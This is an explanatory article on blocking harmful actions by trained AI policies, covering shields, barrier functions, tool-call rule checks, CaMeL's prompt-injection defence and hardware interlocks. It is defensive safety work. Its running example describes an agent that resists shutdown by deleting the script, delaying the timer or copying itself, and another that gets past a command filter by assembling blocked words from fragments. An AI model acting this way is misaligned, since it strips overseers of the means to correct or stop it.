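# Technical methods for preventing trained AI policies from taking specified harmful actions

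## What it means to block an action in a trained policy

Blocking an action, in AI safety, means stopping a trained AI system from doing some specified thing, such as injuring a person or disabling its own off switch. This forbidden action may be a single act or a class of acts, and a block is any mechanism meant to stop it. An off switch is any means people have of stopping a running system, from a red button on a machine to a central order that halts every copy of a program. Guards and stops are old technology. For example, the US Congress required continuous brakes on interstate trains in 1893. Learned systems are harder to block because nobody wrote the behaviour that has to be stopped, and because the system may go on learning after the block is in place.

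### Policies, rewards and activations

A policy is the learned rule by which an AI system turns observations into actions. A robot's policy might take in camera images and joint angles and output motor commands. A software agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line or a browser, and its policy takes in text and outputs commands. Many policies produce probabilities instead of a single choice. The probability that the policy π picks action a in situation s is usually written π(a | s). For example, a robot's policy might assign 0.97 to slowing down near a person and 0.03 to continuing at full speed.

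Reinforcement learning is a common way of producing a policy. The system acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, that scores what just happened. Over many attempts, training makes actions that led to high reward more likely and other actions less likely. The goal is a policy with the highest expected total reward, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], over a task of T steps. Designers specify how results are scored but not how to achieve them, so training can produce methods that none of them had in mind. The learner also has to try unfamiliar actions to find out what reward they bring, and some of those actions will be harmful. The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives this exploration as one reason why reinforcement learning does not guarantee safety by itself, either during training or afterwards.

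A programmer can remove an unwanted action from ordinary software by deleting the lines of code that produce it. Modern policies have no such lines because they are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A layer thus turns one list of numbers h into another, h′ = f(Wh + b), where training has set the values in W and b. The numbers in h and h′ are called activations, and they change with each input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that people design the rules of training and that the behaviours then emerge from billions of adjusted weights. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a similar account of its language model, Claude.

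In small networks built to be legible, the weights behind a very simple skill can be found and set to zero. In large networks, the same parts do many jobs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a single unit may respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so removing it to block one behaviour can damage others. They also warn that correctly identifying a mechanism does not bring reliable control over the behaviour, since other pathways may contribute to it.

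### A robot arm and a software agent

A robot arm that fits parts into a housing might be trained with a reward for every finished housing. The arm mostly works alone, but a worker sometimes steps in to clear a jam, and the forbidden action is to injure that worker. The international standard for industrial robot cells, published in Britain as BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), already covers contact between operators and moving parts, emergency stops and interlocking guards. The 2025 revision dropped the term "collaborative robot". According to the automation supplier IDEC, it refers instead to collaborative tasks, the parts of a robot's sequence when the machine and operator are in the same safeguarded space. The new wording is sensible because the danger depends more on the situation than on the machine. A fast swing of the arm is harmless in an empty cell but could break the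 wrist of someone reaching in, so the block cannot simply ban fast swings.

The other example is a software agent that a company has asked to fix a bug. Partway through the job, it receives a message that its machine is about to be shut down. Such messages can look ordinary. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) includes notices in which the job has nearly used up its budget, an emergency elsewhere needs the computing resources, or the team that requested the work has cancelled it. The agent has a command line, so it could delete the shutdown script, push back the timer, or copy itself to another machine and finish the job there. The forbidden action is interfering with the shutdown.

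An agent can do any of this without fearing death. If it was rewarded in training for completed repairs, it gets no reward once switched off, so any action that keeps the machine running until the repair is done raises its expected reward. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal analysis of how societies halt dangerous systems, makes the more general argument that staying in operation is useful for almost any objective. An agent can also stop too readily. If it halts at any text resembling a shutdown notice, anyone who can plant such text in a file it reads can stop it. Biyani and colleagues count stopping on a planted notice as a failure.

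### Where a block can sit

A block can sit between the policy and the world. Perez points out that a language model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs it. When a model is asked to send an email, it produces a request, and a separate program with access to the email account can send the email or reject the request. Similarly, a controller can compare each movement that a robot arm's policy proposes with a worker's position and substitute a slower movement, and an agent's command line can reject any command that touches the shutdown script. The strictest version is a shield, a separate program that permits only actions after which a stated safety rule can still be kept. These blocks work only if the policy cannot rewrite the checking program or act on the world by another route.

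An action can also be blocked in the machinery. An interlock on the door of the robot cell cuts power to the motors whenever the door is open, whatever the policy commands. A weak motor provides part of the same protection more simply, by limiting how hard the arm can press. The equivalent for the software agent is a power switch that no command from the agent's machine can operate.

Engineers can also work with the network's internal activations. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a property from the activations, might detect that the agent is preparing to tamper with its shutdown before it issues a command. Steering changes the activations. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude's activations showed that it had planned to end the second line of a rhyming couplet with "rabbit" before it began writing the line. When researchers subtracted that concept, Claude ended the line with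 "habit" instead, which kept the rhyme. Similarly, steering a policy away from one harmful action could leave the goal behind it intact, and the policy could then pursue that goal through a different harmful action.

Finally, designers can change which outcomes the policy tends to bring about by changing how it is scored in training. They might score the agent so that an interruption doesn't lower its score, or stop counting housings while a worker is in the cell so that hurrying doesn't raise the arm's score. If this works, the policy attempts no forbidden actions for the other blocks to catch, but designers who rely on it alone have no other block in place if it fails.

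People who work on the problem disagree about where to put their trust, and five positions stand out:

- Advocates of external checks argue that a separate program can enforce a rule on a policy that nobody understands.
- Advocates of physical limits prefer machines that lack the means to do the harm, since no software then has to judge correctly.
- Researchers who study internals expect activations to expose a harmful plan, and to allow its correction, before it becomes an output.
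- A fourth group would remove the motive, on the ground that a capable agent with a reason to get past a barrier will probably find a way.
- Sceptics think that lists of forbidden acts cannot work at all, because a capable policy will turn to the nearest unblocked strategy, the best plan still open to it, which may be almost the same and just as harmful.

### Preventing an act and making it less likely

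The obvious way to discourage an action is to penalise it in training. Suppose the arm earns 1 for each housing and loses 100 for striking the worker, and a shortcut through the shared space yields one extra housing per shift at a 0.5 per cent risk of a strike. The shortcut changes the expected reward by 1 − 0.005 × 100 = +0.5, so training favours it. With a penalty of 1,000, the change is 1 − 0.005 × 1,000 = −4, so training favours avoiding the shortcut. In both cases, the designers have set how much extra output would outweigh an injury. Whether the policy takes the shortcut depends on their numbers and on how well it has learned the risk, and even a large penalty gives no guarantee about situations that training never covered.

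Blocking an action means either that the policy cannot select it, so π(a | s) = 0, or that the command never reaches the motors. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes absolute guarantees, which hold whatever the surroundings do, from probabilistic ones, which keep the risk below a chosen threshold, often over a fixed number of steps. Both kinds of guarantee apply to a model of the world. If the model lists a dangerous position as harmless, a check based on it will let a robot arm move there. A proof about the arm's movements also cannot ensure that its camera recognises a person.

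Making a harmful action less likely may be enough, depending on how often the opportunity arises and what happens after a failure. At one injury per 10,000 shifts, a single robot arm working three shifts a day would injure someone about once every nine years, while a thousand such arms would injure someone about every three days. The software agent is a harder case because even one successful attack on an off switch may be too many, since it can remove the means of correcting the next mistake.

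### Missed violations and false alarms

A block can fail through a missed violation, where a forbidden action gets through, or a false alarm, where the block stops an action that the rules allow. Perez finds both faults in the stop button beside an escalator, a very simple safety device. In February 2026, a man was caught in the steps of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it. He died ten days later. But anyone can also press the button for no reason, and the sudden halt can injure people.

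Automatic blocks often make the trade-off between safety and usefulness explicit. A monitor scores how dangerous each proposed action looks, and a gate lets the action run only if its score is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also stops more harmless actions. A catch rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a block, because a block that never lets a robot arm move would keep it from hitting anyone but also from doing its job.

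False alarms deserve as much attention as misses because forbidden actions are usually rare. Suppose a company's agents issue a million commands a day, and ten of them would interfere with a shutdown. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else will stop nine of the ten, but also about 10,000 harmless commands. Only about one alarm in 1,100 will be real. Reviewers will soon approve flagged commands without reading them, and managers whose projects keep stalling will ask for a higher threshold. Both responses let more violations through. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would leave about 100 false alarms a day, which a small team could examine properly.

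### Specification error and learned adaptation

A block that works exactly as built can still fail to prevent harm because of a specification error, which is a mismatch between the written rule and the harm it was meant to prevent. Such an error is present from the start, even if nobody has noticed it. For example, the rule "the arm must not touch a person" is too narrow, because the arm can still fling a heavy part across the cell or push a trolley into someone's legs. It is also too broad, because it forbids the gentle contact involved in handing over a tool. Similarly, a rule against deleting the shutdown script still allows the agent to rename the script or change the machine's clock.

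Learned adaptation is a later change in the policy, through further training or experience, that restores the blocked outcome or defeats the block. Suppose engineers add a sensor that slows the arm whenever a person is near, then keep training the arm for speed. Movements through a corner that the sensor covers badly will run at full speed and earn more reward, so training will make them more frequent. The arm's policy need not represent the sensor as an obstacle. An agent whose command line rejects certain words may likewise learn to assemble those words from fragments, because attempts that did so completed the repair.

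The two obstacles make each other worse. Every gap in a rule leaves reward available, and reinforcement learning is a procedure for finding such gaps. A fixed policy will exploit only the gaps it has already learned to exploit or can work out during a task. A policy that keeps training against the block will keep searching for more, and may make millions of attempts where a human tester would make a few hundred.

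## The case for checking every action outside the model

Researchers in formal methods, the field that proves properties of software and machines mathematically, generally check each action of a trained policy before it takes effect rather than try to understand the network. Many control engineers do the same. A network may have billions of weights, but the rule its actions must satisfy can be short, and a program that enforces the rule needs only the current situation and the proposed action as inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early paper on the method, argues for it on the grounds that safety criteria can be simple to enforce even when the learning algorithm is intricate.

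A policy can pass many tests and still take a harmful action. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 policies on each of two navigation tasks. In one task, a simulated agent must cross a two-dimensional space without collisions, and the five best policies had none in 100 random trials. The researchers then ran a verification program, which searches all possible inputs for one that makes a network break a rule. It found inputs that would lead to a collision for each of the five policies. In a further comparison, the unshielded policies had collision rates of 0.21 to 0.62 per cent, and a shield reduced all of them to zero. The shield overrode only 5 to 11 per cent of actions but had to run at every step, which multiplied the computation required by 31 to 40. To reduce this, Corsi and colleagues prove in advance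 that the policy is safe in some regions of its input space and run the shield only in the others.

### Building a shield for a corridor

Suppose a delivery robot works in a corridor of six cells, numbered 1 to 6, and cell 6 is the top of a staircase. At each step, the robot can move forward, hold or move back. Cells 1 to 3 are level, and commands work as intended there. Cells 4 and 5 form a polished ramp, where the robot may slide one cell towards the stairs whichever action it takes. This description is a model of the environment. For each cell and action, it lists every cell where the robot might end up, but not how likely each one is.

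The rule comes next, and researchers usually write it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. In this notation, G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". The rule for the corridor is G ¬stairs, which means that the robot is not on the stairs at any step. Rules can also cover timing. Alechina and Logan's *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields* gives the example of a water tank whose valve wears out if it switches too often. Part of the rule is G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close), which means that a valve that closes must stay closed for at least three seconds. To enforce this, a shield has to count the seconds, so each state in its model combines a water level with a counter. The size of the shield can grow as a double exponential of the length of the rule, so long rules can require a lot of computation.

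The designers can work backwards from the stairs. Cell 6 is lost from the start. Every action in cell 5 might end in cell 6, so cell 5 is lost too. Every action in cell 4 might end in cell 5, so cell 4 is also lost. But in cell 3 the robot can stay out of the lost cells by holding or moving back, so the calculation stops there. Cells 1, 2 and 3 form the winning region, the set of states from which the robot can always keep the rule. The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the model, and according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, current methods can handle billions of states.

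A second pass collects the actions that keep the robot inside the winning region. The shield permits every action in cells 1 and 2, but in cell 3 it permits only holding and moving back. A simpler check that blocked only the last step onto the stairs would let the robot enter cell 4, where no command is guaranteed to keep it off the stairs.

The guarantee follows by induction. Every permitted action leads from a safe cell to a safe cell, and every safe cell has at least one permitted action, so a robot that starts in cells 1 to 3 never reaches the stairs. This holds for any policy, including one that selects the forward action at every step. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, give a one-sentence proof of a theorem of this kind for finite environments. Under their shield, an agent never violates its safety constraints if the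 designers already have a safety controller, the agent starts in a state where this controller has a safe action, and the shield's model includes every transition that can occur. The difficulty is in meeting these conditions.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Suppose that in cell 3 the policy assigns probabilities of 0.7 to moving forward, 0.2 to holding and 0.1 to moving back. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three ways to stop the forward move:

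- An action mask removes it before the policy chooses and rescales the rest. For each permitted action a, the new probability is π(a | s) / Σ π(b | s), where the sum runs over all permitted actions b. Holding then has a probability of 0.2 / 0.3 ≈ 0.67, moving back has 0.33, and moving forward has exactly 0.
- Action replacement lets the policy choose first and substitutes a safe action if the choice is unsafe. If the substitute is always to hold, the robot holds with a probability of 0.9.
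- Action projection substitutes the permitted action that is closest to the policy's choice. It needs a measure of distance between actions, so it suits speeds and forces better than a choice among three moves.

A mask is a pre-shield, which limits the policy's options before it chooses. Replacement and projection are post-shields, which act on the choice afterward. A pre-shield has to check every action at every step, while a post-shield only has to check the chosen action and find one safe alternative if that action is unsafe. Designers can also add a post-shield to a finished policy without changing the learning algorithm. But the alternative may be poor. Jin and colleagues warn that a robot with a post-shield can oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck there. Their shield simulates several steps ahead and uses the results to choose among the safe actions.

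Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor. Every method kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Both systems have well-known equations of motion, so the experiments compare the methods only when the model of the system is accurate.

### When some risk is unavoidable

The corridor shield keeps the robot off the ramp, so the robot can't deliver parcels to a door at cell 4. Even when a strict shield leaves a route open, it can force a longer one. In one simulation in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a shield that allowed no risk sent a delivery drone the long way round a building in wind, while shields that allowed a 3 or 5 per cent risk let it fly between the buildings.

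Suppose tests show that moving back is the safest command on the ramp, and that it works nine times in ten but otherwise the robot slides towards the stairs. Let x₄ and x₅ be the lowest achievable probabilities of ever reaching the stairs from cells 4 and 5. Then x₄ = 0.1x₅ and x₅ = 0.9x₄ + 0.1, which gives x₄ ≈ 0.011 and x₅ ≈ 0.11. A probabilistic shield with a threshold of 5 per cent would let the robot step onto cell 4 but not cell 5.

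A threshold on each step doesn't limit the total risk, however. If the robot makes 100 trips to cell 4 and retreats each time, its chance of falling at some point is 1 − (1 − 0.011)¹⁰⁰, or about 67 per cent. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this flaw in the design it favours. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that a common variant, which compares the risk of each action with that of the safest one available, does not guarantee any level of safety. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model like the one above, in which each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities.)

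One remedy, proposed in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025), is to give every state a risk budget, the highest probability of disaster still allowed from there on. When the policy picks an action, it must also assign a budget to each state that might follow. The average of these budgets, weighted by the states' probabilities, may not exceed the current budget, and no state may receive less than its own minimum risk. With a budget of 5 per cent, the robot can make a first trip to cell 4. If it sets aside the minimum of 11 per cent for a slide to cell 5, it returns to cell 3 with a budget of (0.05 − 0.1 × 0.11) / 0.9 ≈ 0.043. After five trips without a slide, less than 1 per cent is left, which is too little for a sixth.

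Any policy in such a shield provably reaches an unsafe state with probability at most p, the initial budget, both during and after training. The proof requires a finite environment with known safety-relevant probabilities, a policy that acts only on the current state and budget, and a starting state whose minimum risk is at most p. In simulations, including a version of Pac-Man with about 100,000 states, the shield kept the risk within the set limit throughout training, for limits ranging from 0.1 to 5 per cent.

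A theorem by Heck and colleagues shows that a shield without such budgets cannot do as well. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and one that wrecks the robot, and the rule allows a 50 per cent risk of a wreck. A policy that would take the destructive action in only one of the rooms obeys the rule, but one that would take it in both breaks the rule. When the robot tries to take the destructive action in one room, a shield cannot tell which of these policies it is following, because they differ only in what the robot would have done in the other room. A shield can both make every policy safe and leave every safe policy alone when the risk threshold is zero, but Heck and colleagues prove that for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment in which no shield can do both.

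This result does not apply to the budget scheme, because the policy must assign budgets in advance, and the budget it assigns to one room limits what it may do in the other.

### Barrier functions for continuous motion

A robot arm moves continuously, so a list of cells describes it badly. Control engineers often use a control barrier function instead, which is a function h(x) of the machine's state x that is zero or above when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. To keep h(x) at or above zero, they require dh/dt ≥ −αh(x), where α is a positive constant. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. Then h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so h never becomes negative if the machine starts in a safe state.

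Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a stationary person. Let h = d − 0.5, where d is the distance between them in metres, and let α be 1 per second. If the robot approaches at speed v, then dh/dt = −v, and the condition becomes v ≤ d − 0.5. The speed limit is therefore 1.0 m/s at 1.5 m and 0.2 m/s at 0.7 m. If the policy outputs 0.8 m/s, the filter leaves the command unchanged at 1.5 m and cuts it to 0.2 m/s at 0.7 m.

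This is a form of action projection. As *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) explains, the filter solves a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program, to find the smallest change to the command that will satisfy the condition. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) uses such programs to combine safety conditions with a controller's other goals in real time, with a focus on cars. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the main theorem, that a controller can keep a system in the safe set if the system has a control barrier function. In practice, this guarantee holds only if the equations of motion are right and the machine can, at every moment, carry out a command that satisfies the condition.

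A moving person makes those conditions harder to meet. If the person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the limit becomes v ≤ d − 0.5 − 1, so at 0.7 m the robot has to back away at 0.8 m/s, which a machine bolted to the floor may be unable to do. Small errors matter less. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed machine stays within a relaxed version of the safe set. With a stationary person, an unmodelled drift of up to 0.1 m/s would bring the robot no closer than 0.4 m.

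A suitable h can be hard to find, especially among moving obstacles. Krasowski and colleagues describe an alternative, model predictive control, which simulates a short stretch of the future. The controller accepts a command only if it can find a plan for then bringing the machine to a state where it can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill. If it cannot find such a plan at the next step, it carries out the rest of the previous one.

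### Checking the tool calls of language agents

The simplest check on an agent's requests to its tools is a permission. The software agent fixing a bug can run under an account that is allowed to edit the company's code but not the shutdown service's files. The operating system will then reject any command to change those files. Permissions are coarse, though, so an agent with permission to send email can usually send it to anyone.

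Rule languages allow finer control. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents one in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent proposes a shell command, a rule might check whether the command touches the shutdown service and, if it does, stop the agent or ask a person. In the paper's tests, such rules prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe code executions and all hazardous actions by simulated robots, and the delays were measured in milliseconds. But when a language model wrote the rules for the robots, they caught only about 71 per cent of the hazards. The enforcement was the same, so the difference came from the quality of the rules.

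*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that defends against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. Suppose a user asks an agent to email some meeting notes to a colleague, and the notes contain a planted instruction to send a copy to a stranger. In an ordinary agent, the same model reads the notes and chooses the next action, so the planted text can change the plan. CaMeL divides these tasks between two models. A privileged model turns the user's request into a plan, written as a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts information from the notes but has no access to tools. An interpreter runs the plan, and text in the notes cannot add steps to it.

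The planted text could still corrupt a value, such as the colleague's address if the plan takes it from the notes. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a rule that checks the call, its arguments and their labels, and then allows or denies the call. For example, a rule could deny any email to an address that came from an untrusted file. *CaMeLoT* extends the system with temporal logic, which lets designers verify properties of a plan before it runs.

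Tests of CaMeL have mostly used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77 per cent of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), it stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that it is much more secure than three simpler defences: restricting the tools available for a task, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text. The same paper argues that the loss of usefulness will probably shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

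These results concern attacks from outside. CaMeL protects a trustworthy planner from untrustworthy data, so separating plans from data would not help if the privileged model itself wrote a plan to delete the shutdown script. Only a rule about that tool call, written beforehand, could stop the deletion.

### Making the check part of the architecture

An external check does nothing if its owner forgets to attach it, so some researchers would build the check into the system that chooses the actions. An action mask already comes close to this. Krasowski and colleagues compare it to an extra layer at the end of the network that prevents it from outputting "move forward" in cell 3. They also propose a version for continuous commands. If a motor accepts speeds from −2 to 2 m/s but only −1 to 1 m/s is currently safe, the layer halves every command.

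Such a layer still needs a program to calculate which outputs are safe, and it can exclude only harms that correspond to particular outputs. A language model's final layer picks one token at a time, and no single token corresponds to an action such as disabling the off switch.

Yann LeCun proposes a more thorough redesign in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His system would choose its actions by searching over candidate plans. A learned world model would predict each plan's outcome, a cost module would score that outcome, and the system would carry out the plan with the lowest cost. Part of the cost module would be hard-wired, so training could not change it. LeCun has since used the term "guardrail objectives" for hard-wired terms that keep the system safe. For example, a robot arm's guardrail objective might assign a very high cost to any predicted collision with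 a person.

The guardrails would apply to every decision, and no prompt could override them. But if a guardrail is only one term in the objective, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it, just as extra output could outweigh the penalty for striking a worker. The search may also exploit errors in the world model, since a dangerous plan gets a low penalty if the model fails to predict the danger.

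*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, extends the idea of shielding to AI systems in general. Their framework combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the model. In the corridor, these were the list of possible moves, the rule G ¬stairs and the backward calculation. The proof may establish this with certainty or only put an upper limit on the probability of harm, but other people must be able to check it, so that they can rely on the result without trusting the AI system that chose the action.

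### The missing world model

Critics object that nobody has an accurate world model for the places where safety matters most, such as a hospital ward or the open internet. Advocates of shields accept that shields depend on a world model, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* calls the need for an approximate one the method's main downside. Alechina and Logan point out that the construction they teach makes this dependence worse, because if the environment does something the model excludes, the resulting state counts as safe. They call this a "debatable choice".

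Advocates reply that the model doesn't have to be accurate as long as it errs on the side of caution. Krasowski and colleagues require it to cover everything the real system might do that is relevant to safety, but it can leave out the rest. The Pac-Man shield ignored the coins, which affect the score but not the danger, and the first corridor shield didn't need the probability of a slide. Caution reduces usefulness, because the more outcomes a model allows for, the fewer actions the shield can permit. If the model allows for every outcome, the shield can't permit any action.

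Where probabilities do matter, designers can estimate them and allow for error in the estimates. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace each probability with a range and build the shield for the worst case in that range. Suppose 10 out of 100 test runs on the ramp ended in a slide. A standard 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from 4.9 to 17.6 per cent. A robust shield would assume 17.6 per cent, which raises the minimum risk of a trip to cell 4 from 1.1 to 3.6 per cent. With 1,000 slides in 10,000 runs, the minimum risk would be only 1.2 per cent.

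If every true probability lies within its estimated range, any policy that complies with the shield provably obeys the rule with at least the required probability. The experiments used a 95 per cent confidence level that all the ranges were right. The method needs a finite set of safety-relevant states and enough samples of every action in every state. It also needs either a list of the transitions that can occur or a lower limit on their probabilities, because samples alone cannot rule out a transition that has not yet been observed.

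In simulation, the robust shields met the required level of safety, while shields built from single best estimates often failed with small or moderate samples. With very few samples, the ranges were sometimes too wide for any shield to exist. Each safety measurement covered 15 episodes, too few to confirm a risk of a few per cent, so the theorem is stronger evidence than the experiments.

Sampling every action also means trying the dangerous ones, which is harmless in a simulator but not in the real world. Two papers address this problem. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the ranges from a fixed set of past data, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) improves the model as the agent explores.

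Another approach uses a backup policy to return the machine to safety. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), the learned policy keeps control at step t only if the backup could still return the machine to a safe region within N steps with probability at least 1 − εₜ. If the εₜ values sum to ε, the probability of a violation over the whole run is at most ε. The theorem requires the machine to start in a region where the backup policy can keep it indefinitely. *RECREG* (2026) proves a similar bound for runs of unlimited length if the backup policy itself meets the safety requirement from every starting state.

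These replies are more convincing for robots than for software agents. A robot arm has known equations of motion and a limited speed, and stopping is usually a safe fallback. A shell command can start other programs or change the rules that apply to later commands, and nobody can list all the states that might follow. Checks on language agents therefore tend not to use a world model. AgentSpec tests whether a proposed action meets the conditions in a rule, and CaMeL adds a check on where the action's arguments came from. Neither predicts what the command will do, so a harmful command can pass if the people who wrote the rules did not foresee it.

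## The case for physical and hardware limits

Engineers who design safety systems for presses, lifts and chemical plants prefer to limit what a machine can physically do, so that nobody has to foresee every harmful command. If a motor can push with at most 100 newtons, no policy output can make it push with 500. Prompts and further training change only what the policy outputs, so they cannot raise that limit.

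Since long before machine learning, factories have kept the program that controls a robot arm separate from the parts that protect people. Engineers design those parts on the assumption that the program may output anything at any time. The same approach therefore applies when a learned policy replaces a hand-written program. The main difference is that a hand-written program usually repeats one path, while a learned policy may use any path within the arm's reach, so the protection has to cover all of them.

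### Stopping a robot arm

The best-known protection in a robot cell is the emergency stop, a red button that opens a circuit the motors need to run. Engineers can wire it to cut the motors' power at once or to brake the arm first, which is often gentler if the arm is heavy. Somebody has to press the button in time, so the international robot standard, ISO 10218:2025, also calls for protection that works automatically.

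The simplest example is the interlock on the cell door. Its contacts stay closed only while the door is shut, and the current through them keeps the motors powered. Opening the door breaks the circuit, as does a cut cable or a loose connector. The interlock is fail-closed, meaning that most faults stop the arm. A contact can still stick shut, so designers fit two and add a relay that prevents a restart if they are in different states. A more common weakness is that workers who have to open the door twenty times a shift sometimes tape the switch down, much as someone might raise a monitor's threshold because it produces too many false alarms.

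Limiting a robot's speed and position requires a safety-rated controller, a computer running a small, fixed program that the policy cannot change. Typically, two processors make the same calculation and either can cut the power. ISO 13849, a standard for such control systems, grades them by their expected rate of dangerous failures. Performance level d, a common target for robots, means one dangerous failure per one million to ten million hours, or roughly 114 to 1,140 years of continuous running. Among a thousand arms running continuously, one controller would fail dangerously every six weeks to fourteen months. A failure injures someone only if a person is in the way at that moment. Engineers can estimate these failure rates from components and tests, but nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for a large neural network.

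Some tasks require contact between arm and worker, and for these the limit applies to force. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification whose contents the 2025 standard absorbed, treats a collision as a moving mass hitting a spring. If all the kinetic energy goes into compressing the spring, ½μv² = F²/2k, and the highest permissible speed is v = F/√(μk). Here F is the force limit for the body part struck, k is that part's stiffness, and μ combines the masses of arm and body as 1/(1/m₁ + 1/m₂). For a brief blow to the chest, the specification gives a force limit of 280 N, a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and a body mass of 40 kg. If the arm's moving mass is 10 kg, μ is 8 kg and the arm may move at up to 0.63 m/s. If the moving mass is 20 kg, the limit falls to 0.49 m/s.

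### How far away the worker has to be

An arm that moves faster than this has to stop before anyone can touch it. The protective separation distance is the smallest gap at which a stop will still succeed:

S = vₕ(tᵣ + tₛ) + vᵣtᵣ + B + C

The person keeps walking at speed vₕ during the system's reaction time tᵣ and the arm's stopping time tₛ. The arm keeps moving at speed vᵣ during the reaction time, then travels a distance B while braking. C is a margin for sensor error and for a hand that reaches past the sensor before the sensor responds.

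Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the usual walking speed in machine-safety standards, while the arm moves towards the person at 1.0 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 s, the arm stops in another 0.3 s and travels 0.15 m while braking, and the margin is 0.20 m. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m and the arm covers 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m before it brakes, so the minimum separation is S = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 m. The controller must begin stopping the arm if the gap shrinks to this distance.

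Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 m to the required distance, so replacing a fast laser scanner with a camera system that takes 0.5 s to recognise a person would raise it to 2.13 m. Slowing the arm shortens the distance, because a slower arm travels less before it starts to brake and then stops sooner. At 0.25 m/s, with a stop that takes 0.1 s and 0.01 m, the distance is only about 0.56 m. Many cells therefore have an outer zone where the arm slows down and an inner zone where it stops.

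The formula does not depend on the policy's goals. It resembles the speed limit from a barrier function, but it allows for delay and runs on separate hardware. If the figures are right, the arm will stop in time even when the policy commands full speed towards the worker. But the figures can be wrong: a person running at 3 m/s covers 1.2 m in the 0.4 s before the arm is still, which is more than the whole separation distance. Worn brakes also lengthen B, so someone has to keep measuring it.

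### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, is the standard example of why independent physical limits matter. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the cases.

The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine had two modes. For electron treatment, it used a weak beam that magnets spread over the patient's skin. For X-ray treatment, it fired a beam with about a hundred times the current at a metal target, which converted the electrons to X-rays, and a filter then evened out the dose. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The strong beam could kill a patient if the target was not in its path. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this. The manufacturer, Atomic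 Energy of Canada Limited, left most of that protection out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a software fault could make it miss an edit completed within that time. The turntable moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", and the operator, who was used to frequent, harmless error messages, pressed the key to proceed. The patient was prescribed 180 rads and received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same fault caused a fatal overdose in another patient at the clinic.

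The Therac-20 had the same software fault. When students in Chicago typed unusual sequences into one, fuses blew and the machine shut down, but nobody received an overdose. This is close to a controlled comparison, because the same bug killed patients on the Therac-25, which lacked the hardware protection. The Therac-20's protective circuits responded to the state of the beam, so they did not need to detect a typing error or a timing fault that no engineer had yet found.

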